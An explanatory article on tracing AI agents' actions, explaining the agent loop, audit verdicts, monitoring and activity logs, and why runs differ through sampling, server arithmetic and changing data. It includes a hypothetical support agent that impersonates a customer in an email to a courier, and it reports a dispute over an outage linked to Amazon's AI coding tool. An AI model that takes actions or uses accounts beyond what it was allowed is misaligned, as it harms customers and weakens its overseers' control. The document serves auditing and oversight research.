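# Tracing the actions of non-deterministic AI agents

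## What it takes to trace an AI agent's actions

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions over several steps with little supervision. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, but they can also query databases, edit code, send emails and issue payments. When one of these actions goes wrong, somebody will want to trace what happened. Traceability is the ability to follow an outcome back to the action that produced it, and from there to the agent and the people behind it. Agents are harder to trace than most software because the same agent can act differently each time it receives the same task, and can act in ways that nobody specified.

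### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), by an engineer at OpenAI, describes the cycle inside Codex, the company's coding agent. Software first assembles a context, which is all the text the model will read: the instructions for the agent, a description of each tool it can use, and the user's request. It then splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number in the model's vocabulary. The model reads the tokens and writes its output one token at a time, computing each new token from all the text before it.

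The model's finished output is either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a short piece of structured text that names a tool and gives the details of the action. An ordinary program reads the tool call and carries out the action, because the model has no direct access to a database or a bank account. The program then adds the result to the context, and the model reads the enlarged context and produces its next output. The cycle ends when the model writes a message to the user without another tool call.

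One request can set off hundreds of tool calls, and each adds to the context. Bolin explains that once the context passes a certain length, Codex replaces it with a shorter one that includes an encrypted item. This matters for tracing because the agent's later actions depend on the replacement instead of the full history, and the software that runs the loop cannot fully read the replacement.

The loop is not peculiar to OpenAI. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for programmers, covers the one in Claude Code, which other companies can embed in their own applications. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, reduce the cycle to a general form: state, output, action, observation, updated state. The state is broader than the context. It takes in the contents of databases, the time on the clock and anything else in the agent's surroundings that might affect what comes back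 from a tool. Two runs can therefore begin with an identical message from the user and still begin in different states. (A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from start to stop, and its trajectory is the sequence of contexts, outputs, actions and observations along the way.)

### The parties, and what each can see

A trajectory usually passes through more than one organisation. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes four roles. The developer builds the system, and there may be several developers, since one company can train the model while another writes the software around it. The deployer runs the agent and offers it to users. Microsoft, for instance, deploys OpenAI's models in its own products. The user gives the agent its instructions. The tool or service provider maintains an outside system that the agent calls, such as a website that sells flights.

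The deployer, tool providers and users see different amounts of the same run. Every input and output passes through the deployer's systems, though the deployer may choose not to keep them, to protect its users' privacy. A tool provider sees only the traffic that reaches its service. A user typically sees the final message and perhaps a few of the steps before it.

### Four questions about order A173

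Hydari and Iqbal illustrate variation with a customer-support agent that can look up orders, issue refunds and pass cases to a human. Given the same complaint, the model might write a call that looks up order A173 or one that escalates the case as a refund dispute. The two calls differ by a few tokens. At a retailer, the first could lead the agent to find that the customer qualifies and refund the money, while with the second the agent would hand the case to a human without issuing a refund.

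Suppose the refund went through, and a month later the retailer's finance department queries it. An investigator has to establish which calls the agent made, in what order, with what details and what results. The payment ledger shows that money left the account, but not whether the agent checked the return date first.

Tracing an action also requires identifying which agent took it. A large retailer may run thousands of copies, or instances, of its support agent at once, each with its own user and history. Some instances may use an older model than others, and some may hand refunds to another agent that specialises in them. The payment company's records of a refund may identify only the retailer.

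Even with all of that settled, the investigator may still not know why the agent issued the refund, because different causes can produce the same sequence of calls. The agent's context may have held an outdated copy of the refund policy, the customer may have lied, or the refund may have been one of several calls that the model was about equally likely to write. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a similar inquiry at an imaginary bank whose chatbot has steered a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. The bank's reviewers need to know which model version, instruction templates and settings were active at the time, whether anyone had applied an emergency fix, and who had approved the deployment. In many organisations, these facts are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

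Identifying the cause of an agent's action does not by itself determine who is responsible for it. If the refund policy in the agent's context was out of date, the fault could lie with the employee who forgot to update it, the supplier of the software that fetched it, or the manager who let the agent pay out money without approval. Several companies often contribute parts to one AI system, and Ojewale and colleagues observe that failures tend to emerge where their contributions meet. The facts of the run narrow down who could be responsible, but deciding among them requires looking at contracts, law and the retailer's own rules.

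A public dispute involving Amazon concerned these last two questions. In December 2025, a service that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending failed in one of the company's 39 regions. The Financial Times reported that the outage came after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding tool, make changes (summarised in Fortune, 2026). Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically "misconfigured access controls", and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual change. The news site GeekWire interpreted the dispute as being about who, or what, is responsible when something goes wrong.

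Both accounts of the cause could be true, since an agent can make a damaging change that a badly set permission allowed. Calling one of them *the* cause largely determines who is blamed, which is presumably why Amazon issued a rebuttal. This was an easy case in terms of the parties involved, because Amazon had made the tool, employed the engineers and run the service that failed.

The records can also be disputed. Fortune also describes internal Amazon documents that initially listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents. According to CNBC, the reference disappeared before the meeting where staff were to discuss the incidents. Amazon has said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it. Without the underlying logs, outsiders have little basis for deciding which account is right.

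### Accountability, auditability and auditing

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three terms that discussions of such cases often conflate. Accountability is the goal, and a system reaches it when an auditor can tell whether it followed the rules and who should answer for any breach. Auditability is a property of a system that produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to do this. Auditing is the work of reconstructing the behaviour, checking it against the policy and assigning responsibility. The retailer's investigator is auditing when they pull the records on order A173. However diligent they are, the audit will fail if the agent left no usable evidence.

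Nian and colleagues say a successful audit ends in a five-part verdict, *V* = (*s*, *c*, *ν*, *r*, *σ*). The action under audit is *s*, and *c* is the context in which the agent took it. The finding that the action complied with or violated a stated policy is *ν*. The responsible component or chain of components is *r*, and *σ* is the guarantee that nobody has altered the record. For order A173, *s* would be the refund and *c* would be the lookups, retries and approvals around it. The chain *r* could run from the customer through the agent and its tools to the payment service.

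The finding *ν* can also be undecidable. If the retailer requires a human to approve every refund above £100 but the log has no field for approvals, nobody can tell from the log whether the refund broke the rule, however many other events it contains.

The verdict has no part for why the model wrote a refund call instead of an escalation. The context *c* is relevant, but an auditor could fill in all five parts without answering that question. The five parts are probably enough for many purposes. A finance department, for example, mostly wants to know whether the refund was proper and whose budget it comes out of. But someone who wants to prevent the next improper refund also needs to know why the model made the call.

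Nian and colleagues claim that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This nearly follows from their definition of accountability, but it matters in practice because companies already monitor their agents through dashboards and may mistake that for the ability to audit them. A dashboard shows an operator that something happened, but it may well omit who approved the action or on whose behalf the agent took it, and often nothing prevents someone from editing the record later.

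Being able to trace actions does not by itself create accountability. Ojewale and colleagues use a more demanding notion of accountability, which requires identifiable actors, a body that can question them and hold them responsible (an internal review, a regulator, a court), possible consequences, and supporting records. A retailer could keep a flawless record of every refund and still be accountable to nobody if no one outside the company has the power to ask for it.

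### How this differs from ordinary software

Before it had an agent, the retailer might have handled complaints with a conventional program that refunded the customer if the goods came back within 30 days and cost less than £50, and otherwise opened a ticket for a human. An auditor who has that code and the record of order A173 can work out what the program did, even if it kept no log, and what it would do with the next order.

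The agent has no such line of code. Its instructions may include the 30-day rule in plain English, but whether the model applies it in a particular run depends on billions of numerical parameters and, usually, on random draws. The auditor normally can't derive the outcome from the instructions, the model and the complaint, so they have to find out what happened from evidence the run left behind.

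Conventional software can also behave differently from one run to the next. When two parts of a program run at the same time, the result can depend on which finishes first, a fault that programmers call a race condition. A program that reads a live database may do something different from one day to the next. Other programs make random choices on purpose. The computer scientist Joshua Kroll gives the example of a computerised lottery in a blog post for the London School of Economics (LSE). A reviewer with the complete code can confirm that it calls for a random selection, but not that the right person won, because the draw depended on things like the time of day and mouse movements, which nobody can recreate afterwards.

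So the difference is one of degree, but it is large. In the lottery program, one known step is random, and the rest of the code determines what follows. Drawing a different ticket can't make the program email the contestants or change the prize. In an agent, the choice of the next action can vary, and the result of that action becomes part of the context for the one after. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a data-analysis agent that might query a database for active accounts in one run and for both active and pending accounts in another. The text of the two queries is nearly the same, yet every later step would work from different data.

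### The proposal: identifiers, monitoring and logs

If an auditor cannot derive what an agent did, somebody has to collect the evidence while the agent runs. Chan and colleagues examined three kinds of measure for doing this, extending earlier work on tracking AI systems in use. The measures are meant to provide what they call visibility, which is information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used.

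An agent identifier shows other parties that an AI agent is involved in an interaction. More specific identifiers also show which agent it is. The support agent could attach an identifier to its refund request, so that the payment company would have a record of the agent's involvement as well as the retailer's name. The identifier can also lead to information such as who deployed the agent and what it has permission to do.

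Real-time monitoring means checking an agent's activity as it occurs, usually automatically, so that the deployer or a tool provider can step in. For example, a monitor might hold any refund above a set amount until a person confirms it. Monitoring does not require storing the agent's activity. Chan and colleagues compare it to a messaging service's filter that deletes harmful messages immediately, without archiving everyone's chats.

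Activity logs provide that archive by recording some or all of an agent's inputs and outputs. Both the deployer and the tool providers can keep them. For order A173, the retailer's log might contain the complaint, the lookup, the text of the refund policy as the model read it, and the refund call. The payment company's log would contain only the refund call.

Chan and colleagues' proposal mainly concerns agents that a deployer runs for its users, since the deployer can already see the inputs and outputs. They separately discuss people who bypass deployers by running agents on their own hardware. They describe milder and more intrusive versions of each measure, and suggest collecting more data for riskier activities. They do not call for immediate adoption. Records of what agents do can reveal what their users do, so they ask for more work on that danger, and on the power such records would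 give governments and deployers, before the measures become compulsory.

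## Why an agent acts differently from one run to the next

The retailer's agent might refund the customer for order A173 in one run and escalate the same complaint in another because the model's random draws came out differently, or because a warehouse worker scanned the returned parcel in between. The customer can't tell these causes apart, but an investigator needs to, since they leave different evidence and have different remedies. The retailer can remove the first cause by switching off the random draws, but parcels will still arrive between runs.

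### Stochastic, non-deterministic and unpredictable

Discussions of AI agents often treat these words as synonyms, which hides the difference between the two cases.

A process is *stochastic* if its outcomes follow a probability distribution. The roll of a fair die is stochastic, because each face has a probability of one in six.

A system is *non-deterministic* if it can behave differently on different runs with the same visible input, whatever the cause. The cause need not be random. An order-tracking page may show "in transit" on Monday and "delivered" on Wednesday to a customer who types the same order number both times, because the page also depends on a database that the customer can't see. Whether a system counts as non-deterministic therefore depends on which inputs are visible, and to whom. (In the theory of computation the word has another meaning, which concerns an idealised machine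 that succeeds if any one of its possible runs succeeds.)

A system is *unpredictable* to an observer who lacks the knowledge or computing power to foresee what it will do. Even a deterministic system can be unpredictable. For example, a pseudo-random number generator is an algorithm that turns a starting number, called a seed, into a long sequence that looks random. Someone who has the seed and the code can compute every number in advance, but someone without the seed can do little better than guess.

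A stochastic system can also be predictable for some purposes. A casino can predict a year's roulette takings fairly well, even though it can't predict a single spin. Similarly, a retailer may know that its agent escalates about a fifth of refund complaints, and hire staff accordingly, without knowing in advance which ones it will escalate.

An agent built on a language model usually fits all three descriptions. It can also be unpredictable because it is open-ended, meaning it can do kinds of things nobody listed in advance. This would be true even if it did the same thing on every run.

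### The agent's state

Hydari and Iqbal write the state of an agent before round *r* of its loop as

*S*ᵣ = (*G*, *C*ᵣ, *M*ᵣ, *Tools*ᵣ, *E*ᵣ)

For the support agent, *G* is the goal of resolving the refund dispute and *C*ᵣ is the conversation so far. *M*ᵣ is material the agent has retrieved or remembered, such as the refund policy and the customer's account history. *Tools*ᵣ is the set of tools available at that moment, and *E*ᵣ is the environment, including the order database, the clock and the queue of cases waiting for human staff.

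The agent's software builds a context from this state, and the model produces an output *Y*ᵣ. The rest of the round follows from the output:

*A*ᵣ = Parse(*Y*ᵣ)

*O*ᵣ = Env(*A*ᵣ; *E*ᵣ)

*S*ᵣ₊₁ = Update(*S*ᵣ, *Y*ᵣ, *A*ᵣ, *O*ᵣ)

The software parses the output into an action *A*ᵣ, such as a call that looks up order A173. The environment carries out the action and returns an observation *O*ᵣ, which depends on both the action and the environment's condition. The software then combines everything into the state for the next round, so a difference at any point can affect every later round.

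One step in this cycle is random by design, namely the production of the output. Hydari and Iqbal describe it with two formulas. The first is

*Y*ᵣ ~ *D*(*P*(· | *S*ᵣ))

Here *P*(· | *S*ᵣ) stands for the probabilities that the model assigns to possible tokens, given the state. *D* is the decoder, the procedure that uses those probabilities to pick tokens, and the sign ~ means "is a random draw from". The second formula is

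*Y*ᵣ = *D*(*P*(· | *S*ᵣ), *R*ᵣ)

The new term, *R*ᵣ, is the internal state of the pseudo-random number generator that the decoder uses for sampling. If *R*ᵣ, the model's parameters, the context, the decoder's settings and the numerical conditions of the computation all stay the same from one run to the next, the output does too.

Both formulas describe the same agent. The first suits anyone who doesn't know *R*ᵣ, which includes nearly everyone who deals with the agent, while the second suits an engineer who controls the whole machine.

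### How the decoder picks a token

A model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. A formula called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

The score of token *i* is *z*ᵢ, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and *T* is a setting called the temperature.

Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy case with four candidate tokens. The model gives a score of 2.5 to looking up the order, 1.35 to escalating the case, 1.0 to asking the customer for clarification and −1.0 to denying the request. At temperature 1 the exponentials of these scores are about 12.182, 3.857, 2.718 and 0.368, which add up to 19.125. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of about 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019.

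To sample, the decoder lays these probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1 and draws a pseudo-random number in that range. The lookup covers 0 to 0.637, and the escalation covers 0.637 to about 0.839. A draw of 0.50 produces a lookup, and a draw of 0.70 produces an escalation.

The chance that two independent runs pick the same token is the sum of the squared probabilities, 0.637² + 0.202² + 0.142² + 0.019², or about 47%. So two runs pick different tokens slightly more often than the same one, even though one token is much more likely than the others. In about 26% of pairs, one run looks up the order and the other escalates.

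Temperature changes how strongly the decoder prefers the favourite. The scores behind the table below are the same throughout.

| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate | Ask to clarify | Deny | Chance that two runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 76% |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 47% |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 32% |

Other settings remove unlikely tokens before the draw. One, called top-*k*, keeps only the *k* most probable. With *k* = 2 in the toy case, the agent could no longer deny the request at this step. The probability of an escalation would rise from 0.202 to about 0.24, because the probability of the removed tokens is redistributed among those that remain.

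The randomness comes from how each token is drawn from the model's scores. Given the same tokens, parameters and numerical conditions, a standard language model applies the same layers in the same order and computes the same scores. A model that writes out its reasoning before acting also draws that reasoning one token at a time, so two runs may reason differently simply because they drew different tokens early on.

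### What a seed fixes

Two copies of a model can sample and still produce identical text if an engineer gives them the same seed. Hydari and Iqbal show this by induction. If both copies start with the same parameters, context and generator state, they compute the same probabilities and take the same draw, so they pick the same token. Each copy adds that token to its context and both generators advance in the same way, so the copies also match on the next token and every one after it. The tutorial includes a short program that loads GPT-2, a small early OpenAI model, twice and samples from each copy with the same seed. On an ordinary processor, both should write the same 40 tokens.

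The induction holds only if equal contexts give equal scores at every step. This is true in the GPT-2 demonstration but may not be in a commercial service. Some companies that sell model access let customers set a seed but promise only best-effort reproducibility, because the systems behind the service can change.

### From one token to another outcome

The tool call that looks up the order is a line of text:

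`{"tool": "lookup_order", "arguments": {"order_id": "A173"}}`

Suppose two runs have written the same tool call up to the quotation mark before the tool's name. The decoder then draws the token that begins "lookup" in one run and the token that begins "escalate" in the other. Each run's next tokens depend on the text it already contains. After "escalate", the likely continuation is "_case" followed by a reason, such as a refund dispute, and the order number may never appear.

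The software parses the first output as a database query and the second as a handover. In the first run, the database returns the purchase date and the price, the model reads them, and a refund becomes a likely next action. In the second run, a human receives the case, and the model never receives those details. The runs initially differed by only one draw, but that draw changed what information was available afterward.

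Small chances of disagreement add up over a long run. If two runs have a 99% chance of agreeing at each step, independently of the other steps, the chance that they agree at every step is about 60% over 50 steps (0.99⁵⁰) and about 13% over 200.

Real steps aren't independent, though, and some are more likely to differ between runs than others. Once the model has written "lookup", the rest of the tool's name is almost certain. Runs tend to diverge where the model has two or more plausible continuations. Many of these differences are harmless, as when one run writes "I'll check that" and another "Let me check that". The calculation explains why long runs rarely match word for word, but a retailer can't use it to estimate how often its agent will decide a refund differently.

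### Why temperature zero is not enough

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draws, because the decoder then always takes the token with the highest score. This is called greedy decoding. (The softmax formula would divide by zero, so programs treat this setting as a special case.) Even without random draws, the same request often produces different outputs in practice.

The variation between runs starts with rounding. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the result of adding several numbers can depend on the order in which the computer adds them. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by Horace He and others at the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an extreme example. In exact arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ equals 0.1, but a computer gives 0 because it rounds 0.1 + 10²⁰ to 10²⁰. If it does the subtraction first, as in 0.1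 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰), it gets 0.1.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, June 2025) contains an example closer to what happens inside a language model. Many models run in a 16-bit number format called BF16, in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Because results are rounded to fit this format, the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 depends on the order of addition. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, and adding 1 gives a result that rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds down to 1, and it rounds down to 1 again after the computer adds 0.0027. In the more precise 32-bit format, FP32, both orders give the same answer.

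Such errors usually don't change which token scores highest, but they can when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, on a different computer set-up, "have" got 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, however small the margin, so the two outputs diverged there.

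Rounding alone doesn't explain why the same computer would add the same numbers in a different order on another run, and Thinking Machines argues that the usual explanation is incomplete. That explanation, which it illustrates with a passage from Yuan and colleagues, is that a graphics processor (GPU) does many calculations in parallel and combines them in whatever order they finish. But the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a GPU, gives exactly the same result each time, and the calculations that a typical language model uses to produce text don't depend on which part of the processor finishes first.

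On this account, the other requests on the server do change from run to run. To save time, a server groups requests from several users into a batch and processes them together. The fastest way to divide up a long sum depends on the batch size, so a change in batch size can change the order of the additions. Because the batch size depends on how busy the server is, a complaint about order A173 might get slightly different scores at noon and at midnight, even though no text from other customers' requests is added to it.

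If the server received the same set of requests again, in the same batches, it would return the same outputs. It is still non-deterministic to each user, because other users' requests affect the result and the user can't see them. This is why the definition of "non-deterministic" refers to visible input.

The group behind SGLang, another program for running language models on servers, has adopted this explanation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) attributes SGLang's variation at temperature zero to changing batches and to how it reuses earlier computations. It takes the claim that batch size is the largest source of variation from an earlier blog post, so it adds little independent evidence on that point.

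Thinking Machines also measured the effect on whole outputs. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large model with downloadable weights, 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 distinct completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the engineers switched to calculations that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 completions matched, but the server ran slower.

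The experiment is convincing because the engineers removed the suspected cause and the variation disappeared. However, they tested only one prompt on one model, so 80 versions may not be typical. A prompt with a shorter or more obvious answer would presumably have produced fewer.

Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero under 12 configurations, combining two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. Accuracy varied most for a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition. In BF16, its accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the configurations, and the standard deviation of its answer length on each problem averaged about 9,200 tokens. In FP32, both standard deviations were zero.

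With only 30 problems, one answer changes the score by more than three points. The same model's accuracy varied by about one point on a larger set of mathematics problems, and the accuracy of two models that don't reason at length varied by less than two points on the competition. The configurations also used different hardware. A deployer with its own machines could keep the hardware constant, but a retailer that buys access to a model from another company usually can't choose which machines process its requests.

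Rounding affects sampled outputs too. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran test prompts on single GPUs in batches with varying sets of other prompts. In all four models tested, token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 moved much less. In the toy example, the probabilities of a lookup, an escalation and a request for clarification all fall between 0.1 and 0.9. The boundary between the lookup and the escalation, at 0.637, would shift slightly depending on the other prompts in the batch, so a draw very close to it could produce either action even with a fixed seed.

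### How much agents vary in practice

For tracing, differences between replies matter only if they change what an agent does. A chatbot that names Queens in one reply and New York City in another, for example, has done no harm.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 trajectories from coding agents. They combined three models with two versions of the surrounding software and ran each combination on 500 real software issues, ten times at temperature zero and ten times at the model's recommended temperature. The share of issues that an agent resolved varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst runs, and temperature zero didn't narrow the spread.

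An overall score hides much of the variation between runs, because an agent can solve different tasks each time and still get a similar score. One of the agents solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% in all five.

A small difference in wording can lead an agent to act differently from one run to the next, even at temperature zero. In one pair of runs at that setting, the agent's task was to change a part of Django, a popular toolkit for building websites, that splits long lists into pages. The reasoning in the two runs was identical for the first 93 tokens. At token 94, one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the first run, the agent then searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched a whole folder, found the right place and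 solved the task. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs typically diverge very early. For one agent, the median position of the first differing token was 5 at its usual temperature and 56 at temperature zero, so using temperature zero delayed the split but did not prevent it.

Coding agents work in a live computing environment, where timing can affect what a command returns, so some of this variation may not have come from the model. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) removed that possibility by giving agents simulated tools that always returned the same answer to the same call. Six models each attempted 19 office tasks ten times at temperature 1. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between runs was 0.87 for the sequence of tools and 0.69 for the details the agents passed to the tools. The final messages to the user were identical less than 5% of the time.

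Runs differed more when the request was vague. The similarity of the details was 0.52 for vague tasks such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", compared with 0.72 for clearly specified tasks. Customer complaints are often vague, so a support agent's similarity may be closer to 0.52.

Yagubyan calls variation in details benign because it didn't predict whether the agent succeeded. Variation in the choice of tools did. Conditions with more consistent tool sequences had a success rate of 90%, against 61% for the rest. It is plausible that variation in details was benign for the tasks in the study, where many of the differences were things like the wording of a search or the format of a date. This may not be true of refunds, where the detail that varies could be the amount. In the study, 60% of first divergences came in the first two steps, but most tasks took only two or three tool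 calls, so there were few later steps where runs could first diverge.

The models in that study date from 2024 and 2025, but newer ones still vary between runs. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a test of financial auditing, includes results from eight runs of each model. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 69% of tasks on an average run, 87% at least once and 44% every time. It therefore passed 43% of the tasks on some runs and failed them on others. For GPT-6 Astra, that share was 63%.

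These figures also show that an agent's chance of success varies widely from task to task. If Claude Opus 5.5 had a 69% chance of passing every task in every run, it would pass all eight runs on only about 5% of tasks. It did so on 44%, because it passes some tasks reliably and others hardly ever. A retailer can expect the same pattern from its support agent, with many complaints that it handles the same way every time and a minority where the outcome could vary between runs.

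An agent can act consistently and still be wrong. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) examined 8,000 runs of four models and found an average of 2.3 to 4.2 distinct sequences of actions per task, depending on the model. The success rate was 82% to 87% on tasks with at most two sequences and 41% to 65% on tasks with four or more. The pattern reversed on the hardest questions. In 52 of the 61 cases in which a model behaved consistently on a hard question, its answer was wrong.

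*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures the consistency of an agent's outcomes separately from the consistency of its trajectories. For an agent that succeeds at a task with frequency *p*, it defines outcome consistency as (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The paper measures trajectory consistency by comparing which actions the agent took across runs and in what order.

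The second measure matters more to an auditor. The support agent could refund order A173 in every run but check the return date before paying in only some of them. Its outcomes would be perfectly consistent, but the runs that skipped the check would break the retailer's rules. Rabanser and colleagues note that varying action sequences complicate compliance auditing for similar reasons.

### Variation from outside the model

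In ordinary use, unlike in the cases so far, the agent rarely faces the same situation twice, even when the customer's message is identical. Hydari and Iqbal list where other parts of the system can introduce differences.

Some causes of variation change the context before the model reads it. An agent often searches a collection of documents, and the search may return the current refund policy in one run and last year's in another because someone has added or re-indexed files. An agent with a memory may have stored a note that the customer complained last month. The deployer may have changed the instructions or withdrawn a tool. In each case the model receives different text, so the model call isn't really a repeat.

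Other differences arise after the model has produced its output. If the tool call has a missing bracket, the software may reject it and ask the model to try again, and the second attempt may choose another action. A slow reply from the payment service can also change what happens, even if the model wrote exactly the same tokens as in a run where everything worked. The software may hand the case to a human or send the refund call again. If the first call did go through, the customer could receive two refunds, unless the payment service recognises the duplicate.

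Changing data is perhaps the most ordinary reason an agent acts differently from one run to the next. The same lookup of order A173 returns "awaiting return" before the warehouse scans the parcel and "returned" afterwards. An agent that refunds only returned goods should act differently before and after the scan. Freezing the database would make the agent more consistent but worse at handling refunds.

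The model can also change. A company that sells access to a model may update it, or alter the systems that run it, without the deployer doing anything. Two identical complaints sent a week apart could then go to different models. The retailer may mistake this lasting change in the agent's behavior for random variation.

If the retailer has kept the full contexts and outputs of two runs, the first difference between them narrows down the source of the variation. A difference in context before the first model call points to retrieval, memory or instructions. If the outputs differ even though the contexts are identical, that points to sampling, the server's arithmetic or a change of model. Hydari and Iqbal classify these sources but don't measure how much each contributes in a working agent.

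The table below adapts that classification to the support agent. "Fix" means making the source the same in every run, and "record" means keeping enough information to show later what happened at that source.

| Where variation enters | Example for order A173 | Can the retailer fix it? | Can the retailer record it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token sampling | The draw produces "escalate" instead of "lookup" | Yes, with greedy decoding or a fixed seed, provided the scores are also the same | Yes, by keeping the output |
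| Server arithmetic | A busier server changes the order of additions and tips a near-tie | On its own servers, at some cost in speed; usually not on another company's | Rarely; mostly it can only measure the effect by repeating runs |
| Model version | The supplier updates the model between two complaints | On its own servers; otherwise only if the supplier keeps the old version available | Only as far as the supplier discloses the version |
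| Context | The search returns last year's refund policy | In tests, by freezing documents, memory, instructions and tools | Yes, by keeping the full text that the model received |
| Parsing, retries and timeouts | A slow payment service leads to a second refund call | Partly; timing is hard to control | Yes, by keeping each attempt and error |
| Tools and live data | The warehouse scans the parcel between two runs | In tests, with saved or simulated data; not in live use | Yes, by keeping what each tool returned |
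| Business outcome | One customer gets a refund and another waits for a human | Not directly, since it results from everything above | Each case, yes; how often outcomes differ can only be measured over many runs |

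## Behaviour that nobody specified, and what testing can show about it

Sampling, rounding and live data can all change what happens to order A173, but the retailer can still list the possible outcomes in advance. The agent will refund the customer, escalate the case, ask for more details or deny the request, and the retailer can have a policy for each. But suppose the agent also has an email account and, in one run, it poses as the customer and emails the courier to find out whether the parcel has been returned. Nobody had thought of this, so the agent had no instructions for or against it.

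Open-ended behaviour of this kind is a different problem from randomness, and repeated testing deals with it much less well.

### Novelty and learnability

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give a formal definition of a stronger property with the same name. They imagine a system that produces a series of artifacts, which could be aircraft designs, strategies for a game or the actions of an agent. An observer studies the artifacts as they appear and tries to predict later ones. Write ℓ(*t*, *T*) for the observer's error in predicting artifact number *T* after seeing only the first *t*. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions, where E stands for the average over any randomness:

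Novelty: for every *t* and every *T* > *t*, there is a later *T*′ > *T* with E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]

Learnability: whenever *t* < *t*′ < *T*, E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]

An open-ended system keeps surprising its observer, but each surprise makes sense once the observer has seen it. The series of things it produces is novel, meaning that an observer who stops studying at any point will always meet something later that is harder to predict than what came before. The series is also learnable, meaning that studying more of it always helps the observer predict the rest.

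Randomness alone does not satisfy this definition. Hughes and colleagues describe a television that shows only static. Every picture is different, but once a viewer has learned the overall distribution, which happens quickly, no picture is harder to predict than any other, so there is no novelty. If someone keeps switching the television to a new and arbitrary kind of static, each switch surprises the viewer, but the earlier channels don't help the viewer predict the next one, so the series isn't learnable.

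Whether a behaviour counts as new depends on what the observer already knows. AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the best human players, repeatedly found strategies that were new to professionals, who could then study them and improve. None of these strategies would have been new to a hypothetical observer who already knew how to play perfectly.

Hughes and colleagues concluded that the language models of 2024 were not open-ended by this standard. A model trained on fixed data can't keep surprising an observer who is able to model the same data, because the observer would eventually have nothing left to learn. They acknowledged that the argument weakens when a model is retrained on new data or works from a changing context. The argument is weaker still for agents that read live databases and websites, because their context is always changing.

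A system can cause a problem for an auditor without meeting the formal definition. If the support agent impersonates a customer once and never does anything unusual again, it has not produced endless novelty, but the retailer still has an email that no policy covers. For tracing, the weaker sense is enough, which is behaviour of a kind that was missing from the list. This sense also depends on the observer, because a retailer that had run agents for years would have a longer list than one that started last week.

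### Four systems, from a thermostat to an agent

Randomness, unpredictability and open-endedness come apart in simple machines.

| System | Does it make random choices? | Can its operator foresee the next action? | Can its operator list every kind of action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Yes | Yes |
| Load balancer that picks servers at random | Yes | Only how often each occurs | Yes |
| Deterministic chess engine stronger than its operator | No | Often not | Yes, the legal moves |
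| Language-model agent with broad tools | Usually | Partly | No |

A thermostat switches the heating on below one temperature and off above another, and anyone who knows the two settings can audit it.

A load balancer spreads incoming requests over several servers. If it chooses among four servers at random, nobody can predict where the next request will go, but the overall distribution is easy to check statistically. Out of 10,000 requests, each server should receive about 2,500, with a standard deviation of about 43. If one server received 2,800, there would almost certainly be a fault.

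A chess engine that makes no random choices can still be hard to predict, because an operator who could foresee all its moves would play as well as it does. Its strategies may well be novel in the sense of Hughes and colleagues. But an auditor can check whether the engine broke the rules without understanding why it chose each move, by comparing the move with the legal ones, usually a few dozen.

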